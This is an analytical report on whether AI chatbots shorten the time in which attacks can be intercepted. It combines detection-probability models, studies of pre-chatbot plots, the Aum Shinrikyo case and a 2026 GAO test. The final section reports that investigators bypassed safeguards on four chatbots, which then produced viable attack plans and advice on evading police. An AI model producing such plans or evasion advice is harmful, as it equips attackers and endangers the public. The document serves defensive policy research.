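# Does AI assistance shorten the time in which an attack can be stopped?

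## The interception window and how to measure it

People planning an act of violence or a break-in to a computer network usually have to pick a target, learn what they need to know, get equipment and prepare before they can act. A relative, shopkeeper or police officer can notice any of these steps, or monitoring software can detect them, and some attacks fail because this happens early enough. Officials and police writers now argue that artificial intelligence, especially chatbots, shortens the time between intent and action.

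In *The Singapore Police Force Scholarship and MHA Scholarships Award Ceremony 2026*, a speech given on 18 August, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam (2026), said that AI "compresses the time between the intent to commit a crime" and the crime itself. He said days of planning become minutes, which leaves police less time to detect a crime, let alone prevent it. He was talking about crime in general and gave no timing data. His two terrorism cases are 17-year-olds whom Singapore detained. One had used a chatbot to write a pledge of allegiance to Islamic State and a manifesto, and the other had sought instructions from one on making ammunition and printing firearms. These cases show that some would-be attackers use chatbots, but the speech gives no evidence on whether either boy got further, or got there sooner, than he would have with a search engine. In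 April the minister had made a narrower claim about computer intrusions. MLex's *Singapore pushes 'sovereign AI' strategy as cyber threats accelerate* (2026) summarises him as warning that new models can find and exploit weaknesses within hours. This claim is easier to check because intrusions tend to leave timestamps.

In March 2026, Alexis d'Amato and colleagues made almost the same argument to American police leaders in *Confronting Terrorist Innovation*, an article in Police Chief Magazine. They write that terrorist use of AI and consumer-grade 3D-printed guns shortens the time between intention and implementation. They offer no measurement, and because they treat the two technologies together, it would be hard to say how much of any effect was due to AI. Where they discuss AI alone, the "shorter warning" partly refers to propaganda that appears within hours of an incident, when it is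 too late to stop the attack.

Must Share News' *Youth radicalisation a ‘growing concern’ in S’pore* reports that, according to Singapore's home affairs ministry, the average time for self-radicalisation fell from 24 months before 2015 to 12 months between 2021 and 2025. These figures measure how long people take to form an intent, not how long they take to act on it. It would also be a mistake to attribute the drop to AI, because the ministry names the internet as the catalyst and the later period starts before chatbots were in wide use.

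The claim that AI assistance shortens the interception window is plausible, but nobody quoted above has tested it. Testing it requires definitions and a little arithmetic, because "less time" can mean several things and only some of them help an attacker.

### Steps, monitors and models

*Intent* is a decision to do harm. *Capability* is the knowledge, skill, equipment and access needed to do harm. The *attack chain* is the sequence of steps a person or group must complete between deciding to do harm and doing it.

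Lowrance and Pfaff's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Disrupt Terrorist Operations* gives a typical list of the stages of a terrorist attack. It starts with ideation and motivation, when the intent forms, followed by target selection, intelligence gathering, planning and preparation, logistics and deployment, the attack itself, and finally escape and publicity. Computer-security specialists use a similar list for intrusions, called the cyber kill chain. Attackers leave traces along the way because they have to communicate and to acquire and move things. Lowrance and Pfaff think attackers are most vulnerable during logistics and deployment, when they leave safe places and assemble what they need. This stage comes late, so outsiders have little time left to act when they can see the most.

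An *interception point* is a step at which someone outside the chain can notice what is happening. A *monitor* is any person, rule or system that watches such a point and can raise an alarm, such as a teacher or a shop's rule about reporting odd purchases. The *interception window* is the time between the first step that someone could notice and the last moment the attack can be stopped. *Response time* is how long someone takes to act effectively after detection.

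*Uplift* means how much better people do at a task with AI than with the internet and other ordinary resources alone. A chatbot that repeats what a search engine would have found just as quickly gives no uplift, even if the transcript looks alarming. A *hosted model* runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can see how people use it and cut them off. Anyone can download an *open-weight model* and run it on their own machine, where no provider can watch.

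### Shortening a step, removing it or moving it

AI can do three different things to a step in an attack chain, and the word "compression" blurs them.

AI assistance can shorten a step in preparing an attack. The attacker still has to write the plan or translate the manual, but the work takes an hour instead of a week.

AI assistance can remove an attacker's need to find an expert or recruit a friend who reads the right language. In *The Next Radical Shooter May Have An AI Assistant*, the former CIA officer Sarah Adams repeats the Singapore minister's claim, but she explains its importance mostly in terms of such removed steps. She argues that every additional person an attacker has to approach, and every additional step, gives somebody another opportunity to see what is going on. Removing the person removes that opportunity, whether or not the attack takes less time to prepare.

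AI assistance can also move a step to a place where someone new can see it. Questions that an attacker might have spread over a library, a web forum and a few acquaintances can end up in one conversation with a hosted model. Adams also points out that this conversation may become the only place where all of those questions appear together. With an open-weight model, the step instead moves out of everyone's sight, which is as bad for a monitor as if the step had been removed.

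Which of these happens decides whether AI hurts the defenders or helps them. A single case can contain all three.

### The chance of at least one alarm

Suppose an attack chain has *n* steps, and monitors detect each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that they miss a given step is 1 − *p*. The chance that they miss every step is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. So the chance of at least one detection is

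1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Long plots seem fragile because each step gives monitors another chance to catch them. With *p* at only 0.1, monitors have a 10% chance of catching a one-step plot and a 47% chance of catching a six-step plot. An attacker who can skip a few steps therefore gains more than the weakness of any single monitor would suggest.

### Timely detection

The formula makes defenses look better than they are, though, because it counts alarms that come too late to be of use. Engineers who protect nuclear sites have worked on this problem for decades. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, set out a method developed at Sandia Laboratories, the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, which was simple enough to run on a programmable calculator. Mary Lynn Garcia later included it in her textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*. The book's appendix *EASI Model* defines the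 result as the probability that the response force is alerted while enough of the attacker's sequence remains for it to respond. Purvis (2013), in *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*, interviewed Garcia and summarized her approach, which puts little value on deterrence and requires that detection be likely enough and that the attacker be delayed long enough for a response.

The central rule is *timely detection*, under which a detection counts only if the time left before the attack succeeds is at least the response time. *A little more on the Critical Detection Point* (2005), a security blog's explanation of Garcia, writes this as TR > TG, where TR is the minimum delay remaining on the attacker's path and TG is the time the guards need. (The two versions differ only in an exact tie.) The *critical detection point* is the last step at which detection is still timely. Training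 slides from the Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) show how to find it by adding up the times of the intruder's actions, working backwards from the last one, and comparing the running total with the response time. An alarm after the critical detection point comes too late to prevent the attack, though it may help the police catch someone.

For a single sensor, EASI multiplies the probability of detection by the probability that the alarm reaches the response force, and then by the probability that a force which has the alarm gets there in time. For a chain of several steps the calculation is

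P(interruption) = the sum, over every step *i*, of *pᵢ* × *cᵢ* × (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pᵢ*₋₁)

where *pᵢ* is the chance that step *i* sets off an alarm that reaches someone who can respond, and *cᵢ* is the chance that an alarm at step *i* comes early enough. The string of brackets is the chance that every earlier step went unnoticed. If all the times are fixed and known, *cᵢ* is 1 up to the critical detection point and 0 after it, and the sum shrinks back to the simple formula, with *n* now counting only the steps that are early enough. Real times vary, so the software takes a mean and a standard deviation for each delay. Gordon and Wyss (2005), in *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness*, who used EASI on an imaginary site with a fence, a portal and a vault, note that the program sets the standard deviation at roughly 30% of the mean unless the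 user changes it. Users can also place the detection at the beginning, middle or end of a task, which matters more than it sounds when a task is long.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still uses this approach in its July 2025 guidance, *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities*. The guidance asks evaluators to estimate, for each credible path, how likely guards are to detect an intruder early enough to interrupt the act. It adds that there is no point in running a detailed simulation if a simple calculation shows that the response force cannot arrive in time.

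The logic used at a nuclear site also applies to a plot in a city, but with less precision. A site operator can hire people to attack a sample fence and time them. Nobody can run such a test on a stranger's intention to hurt someone, and estimates of *p* for a worried parent or a chatbot company are guesses.

### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. An attacker must complete six steps, which last 20, 30, 14, 10, 5 and 1 days. The first two are research and planning, and the rest are practical work that ends with the attack on day 80. Monitors detect each step with probability 0.1, at the end of the step. After an alarm, it takes 7 days before anyone can act effectively.

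At the ends of the six steps, the attacker has 60, 30, 16, 6, 1 and 0 days left. The critical detection point is the end of the third step, the last one with more than 7 days left. There is a 47% chance that somebody notices something at some stage, but only a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) that somebody notices in time.

The table shows what happens to both figures when AI changes one thing.

| What changes | Any alarm | Alarm in time |
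|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 27% |
| The first two steps take a day each; monitors are as likely as before to notice them | 47% | 27% |
| The first two steps take a day each; monitors' chances shrink with the time they have | 35% | 11% |
| The attacker skips the first two steps | 34% | 10% |
| The fourth step takes half a day | 47% | 19% |
| The first two steps move to a hosted model, whose provider detects each with probability 0.3 | 68% | 56% |

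In the second row, planning takes two days instead of 50, which is the kind of compression the minister described, yet the defenders lose nothing. The time that matters to them is between the alarm and the attack, and it still includes the 30 days of practical work. Faster planning hurts the defenders only if it also makes the planning harder to notice, which it may well do. If a monitor has the same small chance of noticing a step on each day it lasts, a step that carried a 10% risk of detection over 20 days carries a risk of about 0.5% when it takes one. Shortening both planning steps this way reduces the chance of timely detection to 11%, almost as low as if the attacker had skipped them. The effect of compression therefore depends in good part on the type of monitor. A neighbour who needs weeks to become uneasy is less likely to notice faster planning, while a filter that reads every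 message has the same chance of detecting it whether the messages arrive over a month or an afternoon.

Shortening the fourth step leaves defenders less time to respond, although monitors are as likely as before to notice something. An alarm at the end of the third step now leaves six and a half days, half a day too few to stop the attack, so it no longer counts. The critical detection point moves back to the end of the second step. Saving nine and a half days late in the chain lowers the defenders' chance of stopping the attack by 8 percentage points, whereas saving 48 days at the start could leave it unchanged.

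Some of that sharp drop comes from treating the times as exact. If every duration, including the response, has EASI's usual 30% spread, an alarm that is half a day late on average will still be in time fairly often. The chance of timely interruption still falls after the cut, but from about 30% to 25% rather than from 27% to 19%.

Response time is measured on the same scale, and defenders control at least part of it. If they could act within five days instead of the invented seven, detection at the fourth step of the original plot would also be in time, and timely detection would rise from 27% to 34%. Winn Schwartau, who applied similar reasoning to computer security under the name "Time Based Security", uses a jewellery-shop burglary to divide a response into parts, such as the seconds it takes to call the police and the seconds the police take to analyse the call. The seven days could likewise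 be divided into the time needed to read the alert, decide whether it is serious, pass it to the right police force and find the person.

The last row shows why a moved step is treated separately from a shortened one. The provider sees the attacker early, with 60 and 30 days left, and more clearly than anyone did before. In this version, AI help makes the attack twice as likely to fail.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

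The steps are not really independent. Somebody who is careful while buying things is probably careful online too, and a loner has few friends to notice anything at any stage. In the extreme case, one plotter in ten is visible at every step and the other nine are visible at none. The chance of timely detection then falls from 27% to 10%, and stays at 10% however many steps there are. Dependence can also help defenders, since traces that mean little separately may look suspicious together. Lowrance and Pfaff complain that existing AI tools for counterterrorism do not combine what they find across the whole attack cycle, and they expect new patterns to appear when analysts do. If they are right, removing an early step loses more than that step's own 10% chance of detection, because it also removes the context that would have made a later trace look suspicious.

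People also ignore alarms, or fail to pass them on. Gordon and Wyss count an intrusion as detected only if the sensor works, the signal reaches the alarm station and somebody assesses it, so an alarm that the officer dismisses is not a detection. Adams, Green and colleagues, in *Between detection and neutralization*, warn that security analysts often assume that communication between those stages doesn't matter. Lowrance and Pfaff note that on 11 September 2001 a computer screening system picked out ten of the 19 hijackers for extra checks, but the only consequence was that staff waited until those hijackers had boarded before loading their luggage.

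For a hosted model this could easily be the weakest part. If only one in three of the provider's detections reaches someone who can act on it, the effective probability is 0.1 per step, and the chance of timely detection drops from the 56% in the table to 27%, the same as without AI. Companies have decent reasons to hold alarms back. Many alarms will be *false positives*, raised about someone who was not planning harm, and as Sarah Adams writes, a question about a firearm does not make anyone a school shooter.

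The calculation also leaves out the number of attackers, because it gives only the chance of stopping one plot that is already under way. If AI helps people carry on when they would have given up at the second step, more attacks can get through even if each is no harder to stop.

Finally, attackers adapt, so security engineers judge a site by its most vulnerable path. The IAEA guidance uses the probability of interruption on that path to measure the whole system. In Gordon and Wyss's imaginary site, the most vulnerable path changed with the protection of the computers that controlled some of the sensors. While the computers were poorly protected, an intruder's best plan was to hack them before breaking in, but as their protection improved, the best plan became to force a way in without hacking.

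The attacker in the invented plot has a similar choice of routes. The chance of timely detection is 27% without AI, 56% with a hosted model, and 10% with an open-weight model that does the work of the first two steps and leaves no trace. By the nuclear engineers' standard, the relevant figure is 10%, because a site has to withstand an attacker who knows where the guards are looking. Police and AI companies face many plotters who differ in care and skill, so the average matters to them too. On these numbers, if every plotter used one of these two kinds of model, defenders would do better than they did before AI as long as more than about 37% of plotters chose the hosted, monitored one.

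## How plots were detected before AI chatbots

The six-step plot in the previous section used invented numbers. Real numbers exist for attacks and plots from before chatbots, but they are patchy, and most come from three American studies.

Two of these are by the FBI. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) covers 63 people who opened fire in public places in the United States between 2000 and 2013. The researchers selected them from 160 shootings, keeping cases with detailed police files and leaving out fights that had escalated into gunfire. *Lone Offender* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2019) covers 52 terrorist attacks by people who acted alone between 1972 and 2015. According to HSToday, a homeland-security news site, the FBI included only attackers who had radicalised mostly in the United States and were the main person planning and carrying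 out the attack.

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) covers 86 terrorist plots against American targets from 1999 to 2009. Plotters carried out 18 of them. The other 68 failed before the attack, mostly because somebody noticed something and the police or the FBI followed it up. This dataset includes successful interceptions, which the FBI studies of attackers lack because they cover only attacks that went ahead.

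### How long attackers took

Silver and colleagues separated planning from preparing. Planning included deciding to attack, choosing a target and working out transport. Preparing meant only getting the means, such as a gun or body armour. They could date the planning of 34 of the 63 shooters, and 26 of those (77%) had planned for a week or longer. Preparing generally took less time. Among the shooters whose preparation they could date, 46% spent a week or longer on it.

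The share of shooters who planned for at least a week could be as low as 41%, if none of those with unknown planning times did, or as high as 87%, if all of them did. It is probably below 77%, because someone who plans for months has more time to leave a journal or computer file for investigators to find.

If the response took seven days, as in the invented plot, an alarm raised by a shopkeeper at the first purchase would have come too late for more than half of these shooters, assuming their preparation continued until the attack. An alarm during the planning would have come in time more often. But planning is largely thinking, and Silver and colleagues often struggled to find any outward sign of when it began. Planning is also where a chatbot most obviously helps. If outsiders could hardly see planning before, shortening it reduces their chance of noticing a plot by less than one might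 expect.

Four of the shooters planned and prepared in under 24 hours. All four had already worried somebody with their behavior, and three had an identifiable grievance. A relative could have seen that something was wrong before any planning or preparation began, though it is less clear what the relative could have reported.

None of the three studies tracks whether attackers were getting faster. Silver and colleagues pool 14 years of shootings into one set of durations, and the Singaporean figures on self-radicalisation cover only the period before an attack chain starts. To show that AI has shortened the time from intent to attack, researchers would need a trend from before AI for comparison.

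### What outsiders could see

Most of the steps in a physical attack that outsiders can notice fall into five kinds: telling others, seeking help or training, buying materials, testing, and watching the target. For each kind that Silver and colleagues counted, the table gives the share of shooters in their study who took such a step. It also sorts the first clue in each of the 68 foiled plots that Strom and colleagues studied into the same kinds.

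| Kind of step | Shooters who took it (Silver and colleagues) | First clues in foiled plots (Strom and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling others | 56% revealed an intent to commit violence | 16 |
| Seeking help or training | No figure | 17 |
| Buying or stockpiling | 40% legally bought a gun for the attack | 0 |
| Testing or rehearsing | No figure | No separate count |
| Watching the target | 14% | 1 |
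| Anything else | – | 34 |

Threat specialists use the word *leakage* for any hint, deliberate or not, that a person intends violence. Seven of the eight shooters under 18 leaked their intent, as did about half of the adults. Most warning signs of any kind appeared in person. Silver and colleagues found that 95% of the shooters had worried somebody by something they said and only 16% by something they did online. The online figure would surely be higher for attacks after 2013.

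WaterISAC's *FBI Report on Lone Offender Terrorism* (2019) lists 96% of the lone terrorists as having produced writing or videos for others to see. The share who gave a useful warning may be lower, since a manifesto that appears on the morning of the attack comes too late. Among Silver and colleagues' shooters, 30% left a message of this kind, usually close to the time of the shooting. A better measure is whether anyone else knew of the planning or preparation, and HSToday reports that someone did in only a quarter of the 52 cases.

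Terrorist groups also signal their intentions in public. In 2024, researchers interviewed 30 counterterrorism practitioners, academics and private-sector specialists about the signs that a group is preparing to attack abroad. Twenty-one cited the group's public statements as a sign that its intent has changed. Several mentioned the Afghan branch of Islamic State, whose propaganda had focused on Russia for at least two years before the group attacked a Moscow concert hall in March 2024. But jihadist groups now publish so much that analysts find it hard to pick out the threats that matter.

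**Seeking help or training** is the largest group of first clues in the table, with 17 cases. In 12 of them, the plotter tried to recruit someone who turned out to be an undercover agent or an informant. Three more plotters were discovered while looking for partners online, and the other two plots were discovered through paramilitary training. The 30 specialists also ranked people first among the signs that a group is becoming more capable, ahead of weapons and money.

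In Strom and colleagues' data, lone attackers carried out about 10 of their 35 plots, or nearly 30%, while groups carried out 8 of 51, or 16%. This fits the idea from the previous section that every additional person is another chance for a leak, but it is weak evidence, because people who work alone may also choose simpler attacks with fewer steps to notice. Officials were worried about lone attackers before chatbots could have had much influence. According to CNA (2025), an American research organisation, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security judged in 2022 that lone attackers posed the most lethal domestic extremist threat, because they radicalise independently and get weapons easily. If AI lets one person do work that used to take three, more plots will resemble those of lone attackers, which police were already worse at stopping.

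**Buying materials.** Strom and colleagues were puzzled that none of the first clues to the 68 plots was a report of stockpiling, since most attacks require weapons or explosives. The police found stockpiles fairly often once they had a reason to search. One possible explanation is that many of the purchases were legal and looked ordinary before anyone was suspicious. Some attackers also don't need to buy a weapon. About a third of the shooters Silver and colleagues studied already owned a gun that they did not seem to have bought for the attack, and another 11% borrowed or took one from somebody they knew.

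**Testing.** Neither the FBI nor Strom and colleagues counted rehearsals separately, so the evidence here is anecdotal. One of the 30 specialists said the Japanese Red Army prepared for its first hijacking by renting a hall and arranging the chairs like aircraft seats. The same specialist said Israel had watched Hamas practise breaching the border fence before the October 2023 attack. Anyone who sees such activity still has to judge whether it is a rehearsal for an attack.

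**Watching the target.** Police forces have put a lot of effort into teaching people to report strangers who photograph buildings, but only one of the 68 foiled plots was discovered through such a report. One reason may be that attackers often know the target already. In Silver and colleagues' data, nearly three-quarters of the shooters had a connection to the place they attacked, often as a pupil or an employee, and could study it while going about their normal lives. Shooters with no connection were more likely to conduct surveillance, so watching for it may still be worthwhile at places where attackers tend to be outsiders.

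Most of the remaining 34 first clues came from police work on something else. Seventeen arose from links to known suspects or earlier acts of terrorism. In 12 cases, officers found the plot while investigating another crime. Half of these crimes were the kind that plotters commit to support an attack, such as robbery, and half were unrelated, such as a parole violation or a traffic offence. Using a chatbot would not make a plotter less likely to be stopped for a traffic offence. Of the clues that AI might eliminate, the 15 from plotters looking for partners seem the most likely to disappear. Some of the 12 tips from the public would probably disappear too, if fewer people knew enough about a plot to report it.

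### From noticing to acting

In Strom and colleagues' data, plots rarely came to light through links between separate investigations or databases, which set off a full investigation in only 3 of the 68 cases. In 31 the first clue was enough, and in 34 officers had to follow it up with searches, surveillance or interviews. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) similarly concluded from failed attacks on the United States that authorities mostly stop plots because they obtain precise information about a particular plan, usually from domestic police and security work. These findings may understate the role of analysis, since secret analytical successes may never become public.

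Attacks often went ahead even though somebody had noticed worrying behaviour. Each of the 63 shooters had worried at least one person, and on average people from three parts of the shooter's life had been worried. Partners, relatives and schoolmates were the most likely to notice. For 83% of the shooters somebody raised the matter with the shooter directly, for 54% somebody did nothing, and for 41% somebody told the police. These figures overlap because several people noticed each shooter's behaviour. Much of what they noticed, such as depression or trouble at work, was not a step in an attack. But when a shooter revealed an intent to commit violence, no bystander reported it to the police.

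That last finding partly reflects how the FBI chose its cases. It studied only shootings that happened, which leaves out any that police prevented because a friend called them. Such cases do appear in Strom and colleagues' data, which include 12 plots foiled after a tip from the public.

News reports on the lone-terrorist study show a similar gap between concern and action. Good Morning America's *FBI stresses prevention, says offenders are 'rarely completely isolated'* reports that bystanders had been concerned about the attacker in every case. According to UPI (2019), somewhat more than half of the people in a position to notice troubling behaviour tried to intervene or voiced their worries.

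Police and intelligence agencies also failed to follow up on clues. Strom and colleagues found earlier warnings in 7 of the 18 plots that went ahead. In four of these, the authorities did not fully pursue the clue or pass it on. In the other three, the attacker was already under investigation or court supervision. Before the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, for instance, police had drafted an affidavit to search one gunman's home because of a complaint that he was boasting online about building bombs. They never carried out the search, and the attack came almost a year later.

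Strom and colleagues also interviewed 20 police officers and analysts about how reports of suspicious activity are passed on. Interviewees tended to send a report upwards if there was any chance of a link to terrorism, and rarely heard what became of it. None of them used a fixed scale to rate reports. This protects the person sending the report from blame, but leaves the sorting to someone higher up who has more to read. Any new source of reports, including AI companies, adds to the number that person has to sort.

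The 30 specialists named the same weaknesses more than a decade later. They thought agencies usually had the data they needed but could not sort it and did not share enough with each other. Before the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, different parts of the Spanish government knew different members of the network, some as suspected terrorists and some as drug dealers or petty criminals. India warned Sri Lanka about the 2019 Easter bombings, but Sri Lankan officials did not trust the information or act on it. One specialist added that the most informative signs of an attack are usually the hardest for outsiders to see. If so, more monitors of the same kind might mostly produce more weak signals.

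### Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on subway trains in central Tokyo. The authorities had more time to stop this attack than they have had to stop most others. *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, a page by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, gives 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured. Other counts are slightly higher.

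*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews and correspondence with the group's former leaders. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the study. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* uses that study to describe how a yoga school gradually turned to violence. In late 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and the leader, Shoko Asahara, had the body burned in secret. Members then killed a friend of the dead man who wanted to leave the group. In November 1989 they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families, and his wife and infant son. There was an Aum badge in the family's home, but the police made no arrests.

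From 1990 Aum tried repeatedly to make and spread biological weapons. Every attempt failed, and the authorities did not notice the first ones. In autumn 1990 police arrested three of the group's leaders for fraud over a land purchase, without knowing that the group was building chemical weapons facilities on the land. Aum's leaders took the arrests to mean that a raid was coming and dismantled their weapons facilities. According to Bleek, they did not revive the biological programme until 1992, more than a year later.

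In 1993 residents near one of Aum's buildings complained about a foul smell and a strange substance falling from the air. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. In April 1994 a group of lawyers told the police that Asahara was talking about sarin in his sermons. Two months later Aum used sarin in a residential area of Matsumoto, and seven people soon died. Local police made an innocent resident their main suspect, but according to a retrospective by the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan, the prefectural police traced purchases of sarin's ingredients to an Aum front company within a month.

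By then the group had told others, bought materials and tested its weapons, and police had information about all three. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of a 2025 book by Takashi Kakimi, the most senior official overseeing the investigation, describes how they responded. In October 1994 the National Police Agency ordered soil samples from around an Aum site in Yamanashi, west of Tokyo. On 16 November its laboratory found sarin residue in them. The police then spent months on two reasonable-sounding concerns. A raid might kill officers, who would need protective clothing from the Defense Agency. The case also needed experienced Tokyo detectives, but Aum's known crimes were all in the jurisdiction of three other prefectures. In February 1995 members of the group abducted a man in Tokyo, and he died in captivity. This gave the Tokyo police jurisdiction, and they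 set the raid for 22 March.

The police had 124 days between the laboratory result and the attack, but they took 126 to respond. Kakimi told The Japan Times (2025), "We were completely behind."

The two-day miss was probably not a coincidence. The attack was apparently meant as a diversion from the raid, and six Aum followers were serving in the Tokyo police, so someone may have warned the group. A newspaper had also reported the sarin residue on its front page on New Year's Day. The calculation in the previous section is based on the attacker's own schedule, but attackers who learn that the police are coming can attack sooner. A faster response helps only if it stays secret or leaves the attackers no time to react.

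The reviewer of Kakimi's book thinks that the police should have raided the group in November. They probably should have, but a policy brief from the Belfer Center at Harvard points out that hindsight in such cases shows which opportunities people missed, not whether a different decision would have prevented the attack. The earlier chances to stop the group look better. The murder of the Sakamoto family came more than five years before the subway attack, and the police could have investigated it properly without foreseeing a chemical attack. Bleek writes that the lack of consequences emboldened the group, so each missed warning may have made the next crime more likely.

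Aum had thousands of members, land, money and a legal status that made the police reluctant to act, so it is a poor model for a teenager with a laptop. But defenders can fail even with five years to stop an attack, so the time available is not all that matters. AI could shorten that time considerably and make little practical difference where the police would not have used the extra time anyway. The lost time would matter more where the police act quickly.

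### Plots missing from the record

Strom and colleagues estimated that the United States was stopping about 80% of terrorist plots intended to cause casualties or destroy critical infrastructure. That figure depends heavily on which plots they counted. They left out more than 135 attacks on property by animal-rights and environmental groups, partly because little information was available on them. The authorities had foiled none of these attacks, so including them would lower the share of foiled plots to about 31%. The exclusion was reasonable, since police give small attacks on property a lower priority, but the difference shows that a single success rate is a poor guide to plots of a different type.

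Other gaps push the figure in the opposite direction. An intelligence agency may never reveal a plot that it stopped, whereas a bombing is hard to keep secret. According to the Belfer Center brief, several widely used terrorism databases exclude foiled attacks. It is also somewhat unclear what "foiled" means when a plotter's chosen accomplice was an undercover agent from the start. Strom and colleagues left out hoaxes and cases that ended in acquittal, but nobody can know how many of the remaining plotters would have made any progress without the agent.

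The FBI's studies have a different limitation, which is that Silver and colleagues had no comparison group for most of what they measured. Their figures show how often shooters gave warning signs, but not how often people with those signs become shooters. That rate must be tiny. The most common sign, apparent trouble with mental health, was present in 62% of the shooters, but by some estimates nearly half of all Americans have symptoms of mental illness at some point in their lives. Silver and colleagues warn against using the signs as a checklist, and suggest that future researchers compare shooters with people whom the police stopped in time and with people who worried others but never meant any harm. Without the second comparison, nobody can estimate how many false positives a monitor would produce by acting on every sign.

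The hardest cases to count are people who decided to attack and then gave up before anybody noticed. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that they probably undercounted plots that ended on their own. This may be the most important omission for the question of AI, because some of these people might have carried on with a chatbot's help.

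## A US government test: attack plans in under 12 hours

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as ordinary users and asked four chatbots to help them plan attacks. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the agency how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security or damage the economy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, reports that all four chatbots produced information an attacker could use, each in less than 12 hours. Hassan said this meant a terrorist could log on and leave with a "concrete playbook" in under 12 hours, according to a statement quoted in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

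The test measured how long planning took, a step that older studies of attackers often couldn't date. It also shows what the companies' safeguards did during the planning, which may matter more for interception.

### How the tests worked

GAO tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used platforms as of April 2026. It randomly assigned two of them to a scenario about a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It ran the test once on each platform. GAO labelled the platforms A to D and did not publish which was which, so nobody can use the results to rank the companies. The companies did not know the tests were happening.

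*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the report, describes the procedure in more detail. The investigators posed as people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with free accounts and later paid for three of the four services to get higher usage limits. They would stop each test as soon as a platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours if it produced none. Every test took less than 12 working hours.

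If GAO counted the 12 hours in the same way, they are hours spent at a keyboard, and someone working two hours an evening could take most of a week. GAO also cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

The investigators then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews. They consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies, visited suggested locations, and looked for the suggested materials in shops. They built nothing, and Brinsa notes that GAO could not verify every step because of safety and time constraints. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology audits, told an interviewer that the experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect. The experts were judging a design on paper, which leaves open whether a beginner could have built the device.

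GAO also defines "viable" narrowly, to mean that a person would probably be able to carry out a plan made with the information. The definition doesn't cover whether the attack would succeed, which depends on things like traffic, weather and the police. So a plan can be viable in GAO's sense and still have a good chance of being stopped by the police.

### What the platforms produced

All four platforms suggested a method and specific locations. Two gave an exact date and time, one suggested a season, and one gave no timing. The plans contained mistakes. One put roads in the wrong place, and another overlooked an obstacle at the site (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*).

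ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that both platforms in the bomb scenario suggested ways to avoid police attention. GAO judged that at least one of them had provided enough to help someone escape detection. Such advice could hurt defenders more than fast planning does. In the invented six-step plot, once the planning is hidden, monitors can detect the plot in time only at the third step, and their chance of doing so is 10%. Advice that halved their chance of noticing that step would lower it to 5%, even if the attacker saved no time.

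It is hard to say whether the advice was good. The investigators checked whether sales of the suggested materials would have to be reported, but it is much harder to test whether a shop assistant or relative would become suspicious.

### Hours rather than weeks or months

According to the summary page for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the danger is speed, because the platforms could turn the information into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". GAO concedes that the information itself was not new.

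The time a chatbot saves is the time planning takes with ordinary resources minus the time it takes with the chatbot, and only the second of these was measured. GAO found that it was under 12 hours in each of four runs. Its summary gives no source for the "weeks or months", and describes no control group of people who tried to produce the same plans with a search engine and no chatbot. The time saved would be real but modest if a determined investigator could have done it that way in three days, and very large if it would have taken ten weeks.

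The estimate has some basis, since most of the shooters whose planning Silver and colleagues could date had taken at least a week. But that time included deciding to attack, which a chatbot may not speed up, and the cases were shootings rather than bombings or attacks on the grid. The researchers also counted calendar days, most of which the shooters presumably spent on other things. Comparing 12 hours of work with several weeks on the calendar therefore exaggerates the difference, and police need to know how much calendar time they have to stop an attack.

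A better test would randomly assign people to plan with a chatbot or with only a search engine, give both groups the same deadline, and have experts grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. Researchers have run similar trials in biology. Running one on attack planning would be uncomfortable, but GAO had already done the harder part by finding experts who could judge the plans.

### Safeguards on every platform

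GAO's prompts set off safeguards on all four platforms, including refusals, removal of information and suspension of an account. According to Brinsa, the investigators' first prompts, prepared in advance, failed on every platform. The investigators then bypassed the safeguards on all four.

Walsh said that one company had reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that about a third got harmless answers, a third were refused, and a third led the chatbot to redirect the user towards something less harmful. Walsh thought the company was almost showing off its safeguards, since GAO had still obtained what it was after. OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three fell short of its current policy.

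Three in 325 is an error rate of just under 1%, which is still too high when a user can send many requests. If every response had that chance of falling short, independently of the others, the formula for at least one alarm gives the user's chance of getting something OpenAI would want to withhold. It would be 1% after one request, 37% after 50 and 95% after 325. The arithmetic that makes long plots fragile helps the attacker here, because a safeguard has to work every time. Grading answers one by one may also be a mistake, since several harmless-looking answers can add up to a plan.

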